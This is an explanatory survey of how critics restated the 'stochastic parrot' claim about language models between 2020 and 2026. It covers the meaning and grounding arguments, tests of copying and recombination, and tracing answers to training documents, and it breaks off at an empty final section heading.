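# How critics restated the claim that language models only mimic text, 2020 to 2026

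## What a language model does and what the critics said in 2021

A language model is a computer system that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The statistical-mimicry critique is a family of claims that these models reproduce patterns of text and lack understanding, reasoning or general intelligence. General intelligence usually means the ability to learn and perform the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, though authors define it differently. The critique got its best-known phrase in March 2021, when four researchers described a language model as a "stochastic parrot". Models have improved a great deal since then, and critics have restated the objection several times, as a claim about meaning, about copying, about reasoning and, lately, about fields where a computer can check the answers. These claims are separate, so evidence that refutes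 one may not affect another.

### From next-token prediction to reasoning models

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. A program then draws one word at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", the model takes the lengthened text as its new input and computes new probabilities, with "the" now at .77 and "your" at .17. The chance of getting "all the" is therefore .44 × .77, or about .34. Repeating these steps many times can produce an essay. The random draw is the "stochastic" part of "stochastic parrot". Real models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the process is called next-token prediction.

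In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train a neural network on this task alone, using billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. At each position the network gives its probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. In the example above, the penalty is 0.82 if the next token is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that".

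A network can lower that penalty by learning many things besides grammar. Jurafsky and Martin point out that it has to pick up some arithmetic to complete "The square root of 4 is", and some literary history to name the author of *A Room of One's Own*. It may also learn to expect "he" after "The professor said that" if many sentences in its training text follow that pattern.

A model fresh from pretraining mostly just continues text. When users asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it wrote a similar request about gravity. Developers fix this in post-training. They train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses ranked by people or other models, to make the preferred kind more probable. A later step, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks with a clear right answer. One of the textbook's examples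 asks how much birdseed a man needs for December, January and February at one cup a day. A program can check the answer, 90 cups, and the model receives a reward if it is correct.

This last step produced reasoning models, which have learned, mostly by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. A chain of thought is intermediate text that breaks the problem into steps. At first, users had to put worked examples in the prompt to get a model to write one, but developers now train models to do it by default.

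Jurafsky and Martin stress that the mechanism stays the same throughout, and that a model still answers a question by predicting tokens. This correctly describes how the model produces text, but it is less helpful for understanding what training rewards. Pretraining rewards the model for matching an existing text. Training with verifiable rewards has no text to match, so a chain of thought that nobody has ever written earns the full reward if the answer is correct. An objection based only on pretraining therefore fits the models of 2020 better than those of 2026.

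### The paper of 2021

The critics of 2021 were writing about the earlier kind of model. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) defined a language model as a system trained on string prediction, and asked in their subtitle whether such models can be too big. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, where her coauthor Angelina McMillan-Major also worked. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell (who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") had led Google's AI ethics team together. Google had asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Her departure in December 2020, which Google called a resignation and she called a firing, made the paper news three months before it was presented.

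Most of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is about the harms of building ever larger models, not about whether machines understand. It lists the largest model of 2019 at 8.3 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and the largest of early 2021 at 1.57 trillion. It cites an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person emits about 5 tonnes a year. Its authors object that the people harmed by such emissions are seldom the people who benefit from the models.

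"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that even a very large sample of the web is skewed. The developers of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, collected its training text by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make the skew worse. One large dataset dropped every page that contained any of about 400 taboo words, which removed pornography but also much writing by gay and transgender people. The paper recommends budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as that budget can document.

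Bender and colleagues raised the question of understanding as part of a complaint about wasted research effort. Models were then beating one test of language comprehension after another, but they wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place". Their empirical reason was that researchers had altered test questions to remove accidental cues, and the altered tests showed that some models had been relying on those cues. Their theoretical reason came from an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, known for its thought experiment about an octopus. That paper argued that a language pairs form with meaning, while the training data contain only form.

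### What the "stochastic parrot" passage claims

The phrase appears a page later, where the paper explains why people find generated text coherent. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed" in training, guided by probabilities about how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". The surrounding passage makes at least four claims of quite different kinds, though readers have since treated this description as a single thesis.

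One argument in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is that a language model has no communicative intent. People who talk to each other share common ground, want to get something across, and keep track of what the other person is thinking. The paper argues that a model can do none of this because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. A footnote suggests distinguishing real intent from mere control over style or topic by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

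In the same sentence, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" denies that the text rests on "any model of the world", or on any model of the reader's state of mind. This is a claim about what is inside the network. A world model, in the sense later researchers have tested, is an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever a text describes, which the network uses when it predicts. The paper inferred from the training data that the network has no such representation, without looking for one.

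The stitching claim concerns the output and where it comes from. Bender has rejected reading it as an accusation of copying, though it can sound like one. In an October 2024 interview published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender explains that "stochastic" signals that the repetition is not verbatim, and that the verb "to parrot", to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor than the bird. This leaves open what is being recombined. A system that recombines five-word fragments and one that recombines abstract patterns of argument both avoid verbatim copying, but they would have very different limits.

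The remaining claim is that people interpret fluent language automatically, and will find intent and coherence in a text whether or not anyone put them there. The paper's most concrete case is a Palestinian man whose Facebook post said "good morning" in Arabic. Machine translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. In the 2024 interview Bender recalled that she and her co-authors had felt on thin ice with this part of the paper, because in late 2020 most language models worked inside larger systems, for instance to choose the most likely wording among candidate transcripts of speech, and few people used them to generate text. It turned out to be a good forecast. The claim also doesn't depend on the other three, because fluent, false text can mislead people even if the system that wrote it has an excellent model of the world.

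### Events that prompted restatements

The phrase "stochastic parrot" spread quickly, and the American Dialect Society voted it the AI-related word of the year for 2023. The models it described kept changing during that time.

- 2020: OpenAI released GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Bender and colleagues wrote with this model in front of them, so their passage already covers a system that produced coherent paragraphs on request.
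- 2022: Jason Wei and colleagues gave the name "emergent abilities" to skills, such as arithmetic in several steps, that were absent or near chance in smaller models and appeared in larger ones. ChatGPT reached the public at the end of the year, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot too.
- 2023: Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft, led a paper that reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in GPT-4. Bubeck and Bender later argued the matter in person at the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* debate.
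- Late 2024: OpenAI released o1, and other developers followed with reasoning models of their own. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) makes the case that the parrot metaphor reached its limits here. Its argument grants the critics something, since it holds that a model can learn reasoning as a behaviour without a complete understanding of the concepts involved.
- May 2026: OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős from 1946, on how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model was an internal one that the public could not use, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.
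- November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and confirmed it the next day.

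The 2026 results are the strongest challenge to the claim that language models only stitch together text from their training data, because there was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. The work could still be described as a recombination of known techniques, as could much of human mathematics. Critics have therefore moved towards claims about what kinds of recombination models can manage, and in which fields.

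### What makes a version testable

A version of the critique is testable if its proponents say, before the result is known, what observation would count against it. For each version, we therefore need to know whether they did so and what happened when somebody checked. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the phrase "stochastic parrots" is refuted under some interpretations and still valid under others, and that confusion persists because nobody defined it clearly. The 2021 passage supports this argument.

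The remark about accidental cues is easy to test. If a model kept its score after researchers removed the cues, that would count against the remark. The denial of a world model is testable too, since researchers can examine a network's internal states, but the authors proposed no such examination and argued that a world model could not be there. The claim about communicative intent is harder to test. If intent depends on whether someone is accountable for the text, then no output, however good, can show whether a model has it. The claim may well be true, but it doesn't help predict which intellectual tasks a model will be able to do, and the distance to general intelligence depends on that. The claim about misled readers can be tested by experiments on people, but it doesn't concern the abilities of machines either.

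The claim that language models stitch text together is the one that most needs a more precise statement, and Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) offer one in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They define a "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", the claim that statistics about which tokens occur together, along with surface patterns such as those of syntax, are enough to explain everything a model does. To test it, they describe invented languages to models in plain English, without sample sentences. The languages have rules that conflict with the patterns of ordinary text. If the hypothesis is true, the models should drift back to familiar wording, so following the rules would count against it.

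The team tested five model set-ups, one of which had only been pretrained. They collected 50 outputs for each rule from each set-up, usually with three wordings of the instructions. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly, but several models failed the harder tasks. The pretrained-only model's outputs shifted less than those of the others.

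I would not read too much into the scale of this: it is a first report on a subset of 14 planned rules.

A few clear cases are enough to support an existence claim, though, and Zimmerman and colleagues claim only some abstraction from meaning, not human-like understanding. A defender of the 2021 paper can fairly answer that its opponents worded the hypothesis, and that Bender and colleagues tied meaning to communicative intent, which these tasks do not test.

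Zimmerman and colleagues also identify when the stitching claim stops being testable. They note that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, then everything their models did was pattern matching. A critic who counts patterns this broadly can fit any result to the claim, and so cannot use it to predict what a model will fail to do.

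## The claim that text alone cannot teach meaning

The 2021 paper took its theoretical argument that language models lack understanding from *Climbing towards NLU* (for "natural language understanding"), a 2020 paper by Bender and her fellow computational linguist Alexander Koller that won an award at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its thesis is that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to ...". This version of the critique comes closest to a proof, so its definitions matter more than its examples, though the examples became much better known.

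### The argument and the octopus

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, where M contains every pair of an expression and an intent in which the expression can convey the intent. For example, someone who asks "Is that window open?" may want the listener to close it. Bender and Koller require a communicative intent to be about something outside language, such as the window. They also recognise a "standing" meaning, which an expression keeps from one use to the next, but they hold that this too needs a link to something external before it can convey an intent.

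The other premise is that text contains expressions but not the intents behind them. A model trained only on text has no data from which to learn how the two are related. By the definition, it therefore cannot learn meaning. An opponent has to dispute the definition, show that text carries more information about intents than Bender and Koller allowed, or show that today's models learn from something besides text.

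In the octopus thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts B off and answers in B's place. Then A builds a coconut catapult, sends the instructions over the cable and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never come across a coconut, so it can only send a vague, statistically likely reply, and if that reply makes sense to A, it is because A has read meaning into it. The example shows what a learner lacks if it knows which words go together but not what they stand for. A second example shows why knowing what words stand for is useful. An angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for advice. To give a useful reply, the octopus would have to picture a new situation,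 anticipate what A needs and work out a solution.

It isn't obvious whether the octopus thought experiment predicts how a model will behave. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020), a long analysis of the debate, quotes remarks Bender and Koller made in the conference's online chat. Bender wrote that "the point isn't really whether O could fool A", since the experiment was meant to show what a model's input lacks. Koller thought that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a system that has learned only form. His claim is about behaviour, unlike John Searle's argument in the Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment about answering questions in Chinese by following rules. Searle denied that there would be any understanding even if nobody could tell the answers from a Chinese speaker's. Koller's claim could turn out to be false, although "eventually" specifies no task or deadline.

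### "Three plus five equals"

Bender and Koller made one testable prediction. In an appendix they gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals", and it failed to complete the sum. They concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2 and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning a language model trained only to predict text. They also asked GPT-2 for help against a bear and got little coherent advice.

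GPT-3, released the same year, was far larger but had also learned only by predicting text. The blogger Gwern Branwen ran several of the prompts through it, and Michael reports that it got the arithmetic right and, "with some cajoling", gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. The arithmetic result refutes Bender and Koller's claim about any pure language model, as they worded it. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a set of teaching materials, asks students where the argument that form alone cannot teach arithmetic might have gone wrong.

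A defender of the prediction can reply that GPT-3 may have recalled the sum of three and five, which must appear on many web pages. But the prediction was about whether a model could complete the sum at all, so recall would not make it correct. Longer sums give better evidence of whether GPT-3 was calculating. Its wrong answers to them often came from failing to carry a 1, which its developers took as a sign that it was trying to calculate. However, a model that had memorised single-digit sums and applied them column by column might make the same mistake.

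The bear is weaker evidence for either side. Michael thinks GPT-3 was probably recalling something like the National Park Service's advice on bears, which has little to do with handling a new situation. But GPT-2's failures also proved less than they seemed to, because its task was to continue web text, and even an atom-for-atom copy of a human would give false or useless answers if given that task. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that the language models of their day often gave plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult.

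### Whether meaning needs a link to the world

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition. They object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and a thing in the world. People understand "justice", though it refers to no object, and "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine can exist. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to a class of objects. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass or larger than a house, and anyone who knows the word could still recognise them as stamps.

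Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept such as "stamp" gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. People pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. If it is right, a model can learn a good deal of meaning from text, because human concepts produced the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which gravity produced. They accept that a model's concepts may be incomplete. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, just as people once did not know that water is H₂O, but in both cases the concept still has some meaning.

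If meaning consists only of relations between concepts, an indefinite number of conceptual networks could be equally coherent, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what would pick out the one that fits our world. Relations may be all there is to know about a word like "and", but not about "coconut". *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* similarly argues that without a preference for simple theories, the octopus would have a practically infinite number of ideas about what the islanders are discussing. With such a preference, it might do rather well. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares a capable octopus to scientists, who form hypotheses about microscopic causes they cannot see, but leaves open whether the octopus would represent the catapult.

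Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that reference matters and argue that models can have it. They point out that people use "grounding" for at least five things: a representation's connection to a thing in the world, to sense impressions and movements, to other words, to the common ground between two speakers, or to facts in a database. Only the first answers the octopus argument, because the others connect representations to more representations.

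Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can have this link, and they start from human speech. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any, yet their words refer to it because they learned the term through a chain of speakers that leads back to someone who had. A language model could be at the end of the same kind of chain. The chain isn't enough, though, because a representation must also be able to be wrong about the thing it represents, and next-token prediction only makes a model right or wrong about the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière think post-training on human feedback supplies a standard for being right or wrong about the world, because raters reward answers for being true.

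That last step is open to question. Raters directly reward answers they believe or like, so a critic could say that the model has only acquired the function of pleasing them. Coelho Mollo and Millière also set communicative intent aside and do not claim that models understand. They are answering the charge that a model's words refer to nothing, and a defender of the 2020 definition can accept their account and still question whether the model has communicative intent. Researchers were divided on the larger question. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the respondents to a 2022 survey of the field agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

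### What an ideal learner could get from text

Bender and Koller also imagined training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, and then asking it to run a program. They thought the model would fail, because code contains no information about how to execute it. Critics answered that programmers also publish tests. A line such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" states what value a variable has, and most published tests pass, so a model that learns to predict them learns something about what code does. Bender and Koller had granted in their paper that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java this way, but added that its developer would first have to equip it to recognise tests, which would count as partial grounding. Michael doubts that this step is necessary, because a model in effect has to evaluate the function to predict the missing half of a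 test.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues worked out how much an ideal learner could learn from assertions that two expressions are equal. The learner may ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It must convert every expression into a representation. A second program, without access to the oracle, must then use any two representations to tell whether the expressions are equal in a given context. A learner whose representations always allow this "emulates" the language.

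Emulation is possible for every strongly transparent language, meaning one in which an expression has the same value wherever it appears. Sums of whole numbers are an example. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, checks whether each one equals the given expression, and records the position of the first that does. Both "4" and "2+2" receive the position of "4", so comparing positions shows that they are equal.

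Variables and pronouns break this property because their values change with context. For languages without the property, Merrill and colleagues construct a family that no learner can emulate. Each program contains a number n and checks whether n is smaller than a secret constant M, which may be infinite. The learner must determine for which n this check has the same value as "True". If M is infinite, every query returns "equal", and the learner must stop after finitely many queries, the largest of which might be n = 1,000. If M had been 1,001, the learner would have received the same answers and built the same representations, which would be wrong for every n from 1,001 upwards.

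This gives Bender and Koller some support, because it shows that even unlimited evidence about which expressions are equal can be insufficient. But the standard is strict, since one mistake on a number of any size counts as failure. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeated halving, which takes about 20 queries for a maximum of one million. A person limited to the same questions would also fail when n has no maximum, so the theorem doesn't mark a difference between machines and people. Merrill and colleagues expect natural languages to be harder than code, but they prove nothing about them.

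Actual models follow the same pattern. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), researchers trained models only on expressions from a strongly transparent logic language. The models learned to compare and evaluate those expressions' values consistently, but they had difficulty when the researchers removed the transparency and kept everything else the same. So a text-only model can learn what some expressions evaluate to, and how much it learns depends on the language.

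### Models that learn from more than text

The word "only" in the thesis has become more important as training has changed. Bender and Koller wrote that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its text came with grounding data, to the extent that the data represent the communicative intent. Gyges uses this passage against them in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, a hostile essay on the stochastic-parrot thesis. Developers now train the major models on images as well as text, and reward them for code that passes its tests, proofs that a program can check and answers that people rate highly. If a unit test counts as partial grounding, these models have a great deal of it. Gyges concludes that defenders of the argument must either restrict it to systems that no longer lead the field or extend it beyond its premises.

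The qualification about intent deserves more weight than Gyges gives it. A unit test specifies what a function should return, which is most of what its programmer meant, but nothing comparable exists for what a novelist or a grieving friend meant. The extra training therefore grounds some uses of language much better than others, and the 2020 paper offers no way to measure how much is enough.

Michael had argued in 2020 that being shown what a few words refer to might take a learner a long way. Suppose the octopus has learned from the cable where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those words refer to. If it then comes ashore and A shows it what "light", "warm" and "saturated" look like, along with their opposites, it can use "lavender" correctly without having been shown anything lavender, so it must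 have learned part of the word's meaning underwater. Bender accepted in the conference chat that a "toe hold" combined with the structure of language can in principle take a learner "a long ways".

Bender and Koller's original paper already made the concession about grounding data. Because of it, their argument that one side of the relation is missing does not by itself rule out meaning in models that also learn from images, and the dispute about those models becomes one of degree. They conceded little about models trained on text alone, apart from the case of code with tests, and nothing about whether any model has intents of its own. Coelho Mollo and Millière would regard images as a poor dividing line, because pictures are also records that people made, and they think a model can have reference without pictures and lack it with them. The 2020 paper also leaves open what a model with only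 a little grounding would be unable to do. If a little grounding is enough for a model to learn a lot, such a model could still be very capable.

### Meaning and the distance to general intelligence

As a claim about meaning, the argument does not limit what a model can do. Its conclusion is that a certain relation is absent, but a system without that relation could in principle solve any problem put to it in writing. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts the proof under some mainstream definitions of meaning but warns about how others have used it. One group of researchers cited the proof as the motivation for a new technique for training language models, as if it had identified a flaw that better training could repair. A model improved by that technique would still learn from form alone, so the proof would still apply to it.

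The side claims did imply a limit. If no pure language model could add three and five, further scaling would have been a poor route to general intelligence on any definition that includes arithmetic. That claim about addition failed within a year. Koller's expectation that open-ended conversation would expose a system that had learned only form also implies a limit, since a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities could hold such a conversation. Koller has still not given a date for this, and the main developers no longer build the kind of model he had in mind.

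## The claim that models stitch together text they have seen

Whether or not text can teach meaning, a model may in practice do something much simpler. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) described this as stitching together sequences of words, and people have read that phrase in at least three ways.

If the claim means that models copy passages of their training text, then a model could never write anything long that is not already in the data. Under the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, a model can write new sentences, but only in familiar wording, whatever an instruction asks for. In 2026, Bender uses the word "remix", which also allows new sentences. Like "stitching", it doesn't specify the size or kind of the pieces, so it rules out very little.

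The claim is easiest to check if it means that models copy, because researchers can search the training text for matches. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the training text of three models whose developers had published it in full, about 6 trillion tokens for the largest model, OLMo 3. They counted an output as copied if it contained a run of at least 50 tokens that also occurs word for word in the training text. Fewer than 1% of outputs were copied when the prompt was an everyday sentence, and 9% to 14% were when it was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, OLMo 3 reached 41%, mostly with coding exercises and other code.

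These models had no post-training, so the rates for chatbots may differ. Still, copying is a poor description of how the models answer ordinary prompts. The longest matching run in those answers averaged 13 to 18 tokens, in outputs of up to 256. But a system could build new text from pieces that short, so the search doesn't rule out the other two readings.

### Counting word sequences and computing with them

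The simplest system that fits the stitching description is an n-gram model, which counts how often each word follows a given run of words. If it has to continue "The vet weighed the ocelot and wrote down its" and that run never occurs in the training text, the model uses a shorter run, such as "wrote down its", which leaves out the vet and the weighing. Almost all possible long runs are missing from the training text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ runs of four tokens, roughly a million times the number of tokens in OLMo 3's training text.

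A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, does not keep such counts. It turns each token into a long list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier positions into the numbers at each position, and a second step transforms the result. The network computes the next token's probabilities from the final numbers. Words used in similar ways get similar numbers, so what the network has learned about weighing cats can carry over to an ocelot.

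Some critics think this difference matters less than it seems. Højer's *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) describes a language model as a finite-order Markov process, a random process in which the next step depends only on a limited stretch of the past. A language model fits this definition because it can read at most some number L of tokens, so only the last L affect its next-token probabilities. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) had already described models this way. On this view, a model is a fixed function from contexts to probabilities, and what people call reasoning consists of regularities in that function.

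Højer proposes two measures of those regularities: how much the probabilities change when a problem is reworded without changing its logic, and how far the probability of a valid conclusion, given the premises, falls short of 1. Next-token training does not guarantee that either number will be small, and Højer cites tests in which models made errors on altered versions of familiar problems. Højer concludes that a model's apparent logic is a by-product of its data, and that "inference" is a better word for it than "reasoning".

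The Markov description is correct, but it fits too many systems to show what a model can do. It also fits a calculator that takes the input "17 + 25 =" and prints 42 with probability 1. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of 1,000 tokens, a table with a row for each context would need about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ rows. No network stores such a table, so a useful account must explain how the network computes next-token probabilities for a context that did not appear in its training data. Højer accepts that simple Markov models are far less expressive than modern language models, and cites a proof that writing a chain of thought makes a model more expressive still.

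The lack of a guarantee is a fair point about reliability, but it does not show that a model cannot reason, since both of Højer's numbers could turn out to be tiny on new problems. Højer says that such measurements would only illustrate how stable the function is. On that view, although the measures are testable, no result could count against the claim that models do not reason.

### More combinations than the training data can hold

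Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, took the stochastic-parrot view to be that everything a model can do was already somewhere in its training text. They replied by counting combinations of skills, such as using a metaphor or working out what a pronoun refers to.

There are 210 ways to choose four skills from 10, and 3,921,225 ways to choose four from 100. Suppose the training data contain a million texts, each of which uses four of the 100 skills. These texts can include at most a million combinations, about 26% of the total. If testing shows that the model can handle 90% of all combinations, at least 2.5 million of the combinations it can handle were not in the training data.

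Arora and Goyal's theory offers some support for that "if." Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. In the theory, each text uses a random set of skills, so the mistakes cannot be concentrated on a large share of the skills. Arora and Goyal use the mathematics of random graphs to bound the number of skills on which the model does much worse than average. Now suppose that a tenfold increase in scale halves the error rate to 5%. If the texts are joined in pairs, at most 10% of the pairs contain a mistake, so the guarantee that held for single skills now holds for pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase extends it to combinations of four.

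The proof assumes that texts draw their skills independently. This is not quite true of real texts, since metaphors are more common in poems than in tax law, though Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text such as news and mathematics. They also assume that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood a text, and that mistakes on them track the avoidable part of its prediction error. Finally, they assume that the scaling laws hold, meaning that error on unseen text falls with the regularity observed so far as models and data grow. The proof depends heavily on this last assumption, and a critic could fairly object that it builds in success on new texts of the same kind as the training data. The theory does not cover other kinds of text.

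Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tested the idea on actual models. They drew skills at random from a list of 101, added a random topic, and asked for a short text that used all the skills. One task was to write about duelling, using a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote as a duellist whose victory was as certain as an object's fall, and who would blame any defeat on uneven ground. Its first answer had four sentences, one over the limit, and it corrected this when asked to check.

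On the best of three attempts, GPT-4 got full marks on 94% of tasks with two skills, 52% with four and 29% with six. Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, managed 28% with two skills and none with four. GPT-4 also graded the answers, though Yu and colleagues spot-checked its marks. Under stricter rules, which excluded the most common skills and gave no credit for naming a skill in the text, GPT-4 scored 8% with six skills. Yu and colleagues estimated from word frequencies that the training data could cover at most 0.1% of those combinations, so nearly all the successes must have involved new combinations. The estimate assumes the skills occur independently, which they verified only for pairs.

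GPT-4 had therefore gone beyond combinations it had seen. A defender of the strong hypothesis could still reply that GPT-4's sentences each looked like ordinary English, so surface statistics might have been enough to produce them.

### Languages that no corpus contains

Zimmerman and colleagues designed their invented languages, which have no sample sentences, to rule out that answer. Their first results cover three families of rules.

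The story rules test whether models merely echo odd strings from the prompt. One version of the prompt lists letter pairs that are rare in English but asks for an ordinary English story. Another uses the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asks for a story in that language.

The double-verb rules require the model to add an irrelevant second verb to every verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A stricter wording also requires the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning. The paired verbs were less similar under the stricter wording in all five set-ups, but only some models added the ending as often as the rules required.

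The translation rules are the hardest, with roughly 15 constraints in the easier task and 17 in the harder one. The easier task is to translate between two invented languages. The ending "-qw" marks the past in one language and the future in the other, so a model that copies the endings gets the tenses wrong. The harder task mostly uses digits and punctuation, and the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt.

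The table gives the median share of rare letter pairs in the stories and a translation score from 0 to 1 that averages exact matches with closeness to the answer key. The team first removed surrounding English, such as comments on the task, for three of the set-ups, but not for Llama or for Qwen with thinking off.

| Model | Rare pairs when only listed | Rare pairs when told to use them | Easier translation | Harder translation |
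|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, thinking on | 2.1% | 62.9% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 56.6% | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Qwen, thinking off | 4.2% | 39.6% | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| OLMo | 0.6% | 70.7% | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Llama (pretrained only) | 0% | 0.04% | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Four of the five set-ups clearly distinguished using the letter pairs from merely seeing them. On the harder translation, OLMo and Llama did no better than random strings of the permitted characters, while Qwen with thinking on sometimes matched an answer key exactly. To see whether word counts could explain such successes, the team tested an n-gram model based on large training corpora on 12 versions of the translation prompts. It predicted a correct next token for only one version, and for none when the team also accounted for token order.

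Zimmerman and colleagues do not claim to have shown reasoning. They looked only at outputs, so they cannot tell whether a model that failed had missed the rule or had grasped it but could not produce the required form. They also call their comparison of the models exploratory. They conclude that the strong hypothesis fails even for models that have only been pretrained, but their evidence for this is thinner. Llama beat random strings on the easier translation and responded to the stricter verb rule, but its stories did not reliably separate use from exposure. The case against the hypothesis is much stronger for models with post-training, which are the ones people use.

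### Tracing answers back to documents

Another way to find out what a model recombines is to identify the training documents its answers depend on. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Retraining a model without each document in turn would take far too much computation, so they used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a document had counted for slightly more in training. They scored 5 million documents against 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions for each model.

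For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, it appeared there twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, even though answers to many of the intermediate steps were elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for the mathematical questions explained how to do the task. For questions about the slope of a line, they included a JavaScript function that computes a slope and a multiple-choice exercise on the formula. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers.

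The models had learned a procedure and applied it to new numbers, which is more than copying or matching surface wording. This still fits "remix", and it may also fit what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, or answering by recalling and adapting similar material. It fits badly with a remark from Bender's lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball. Ruis and colleagues had chosen kinds of problem on which the models got at least 80 out of 100 right, a score that guessing would not produce.

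They sampled only a small part of the training data, so they could have missed rare documents that contained the answers, though they think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left out the documents used in post-training, and their questions covered only three kinds of elementary mathematics.

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining on data generated by explicit algorithms improves particular reasoning skills, which supports the idea that models learn procedures from examples. *DebugLM* (2026) warns that tracing answers after the fact becomes unstable when developers train a model in several stages with different goals, as they now do. It proposes training the model to report where its knowledge came from.

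*Prototype Language Models* (2026) proposes a model whose predictions pass through traceable examples, and predicts that memorised text will depend on a few sources and generalisation on many. But in the larger model that Ruis and colleagues studied, influence was slightly more concentrated for mathematics than for facts, perhaps because a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it. The spread of influence alone may therefore be a poor test of whether a model is reciting.

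### How far away the strong hypothesis would put general intelligence

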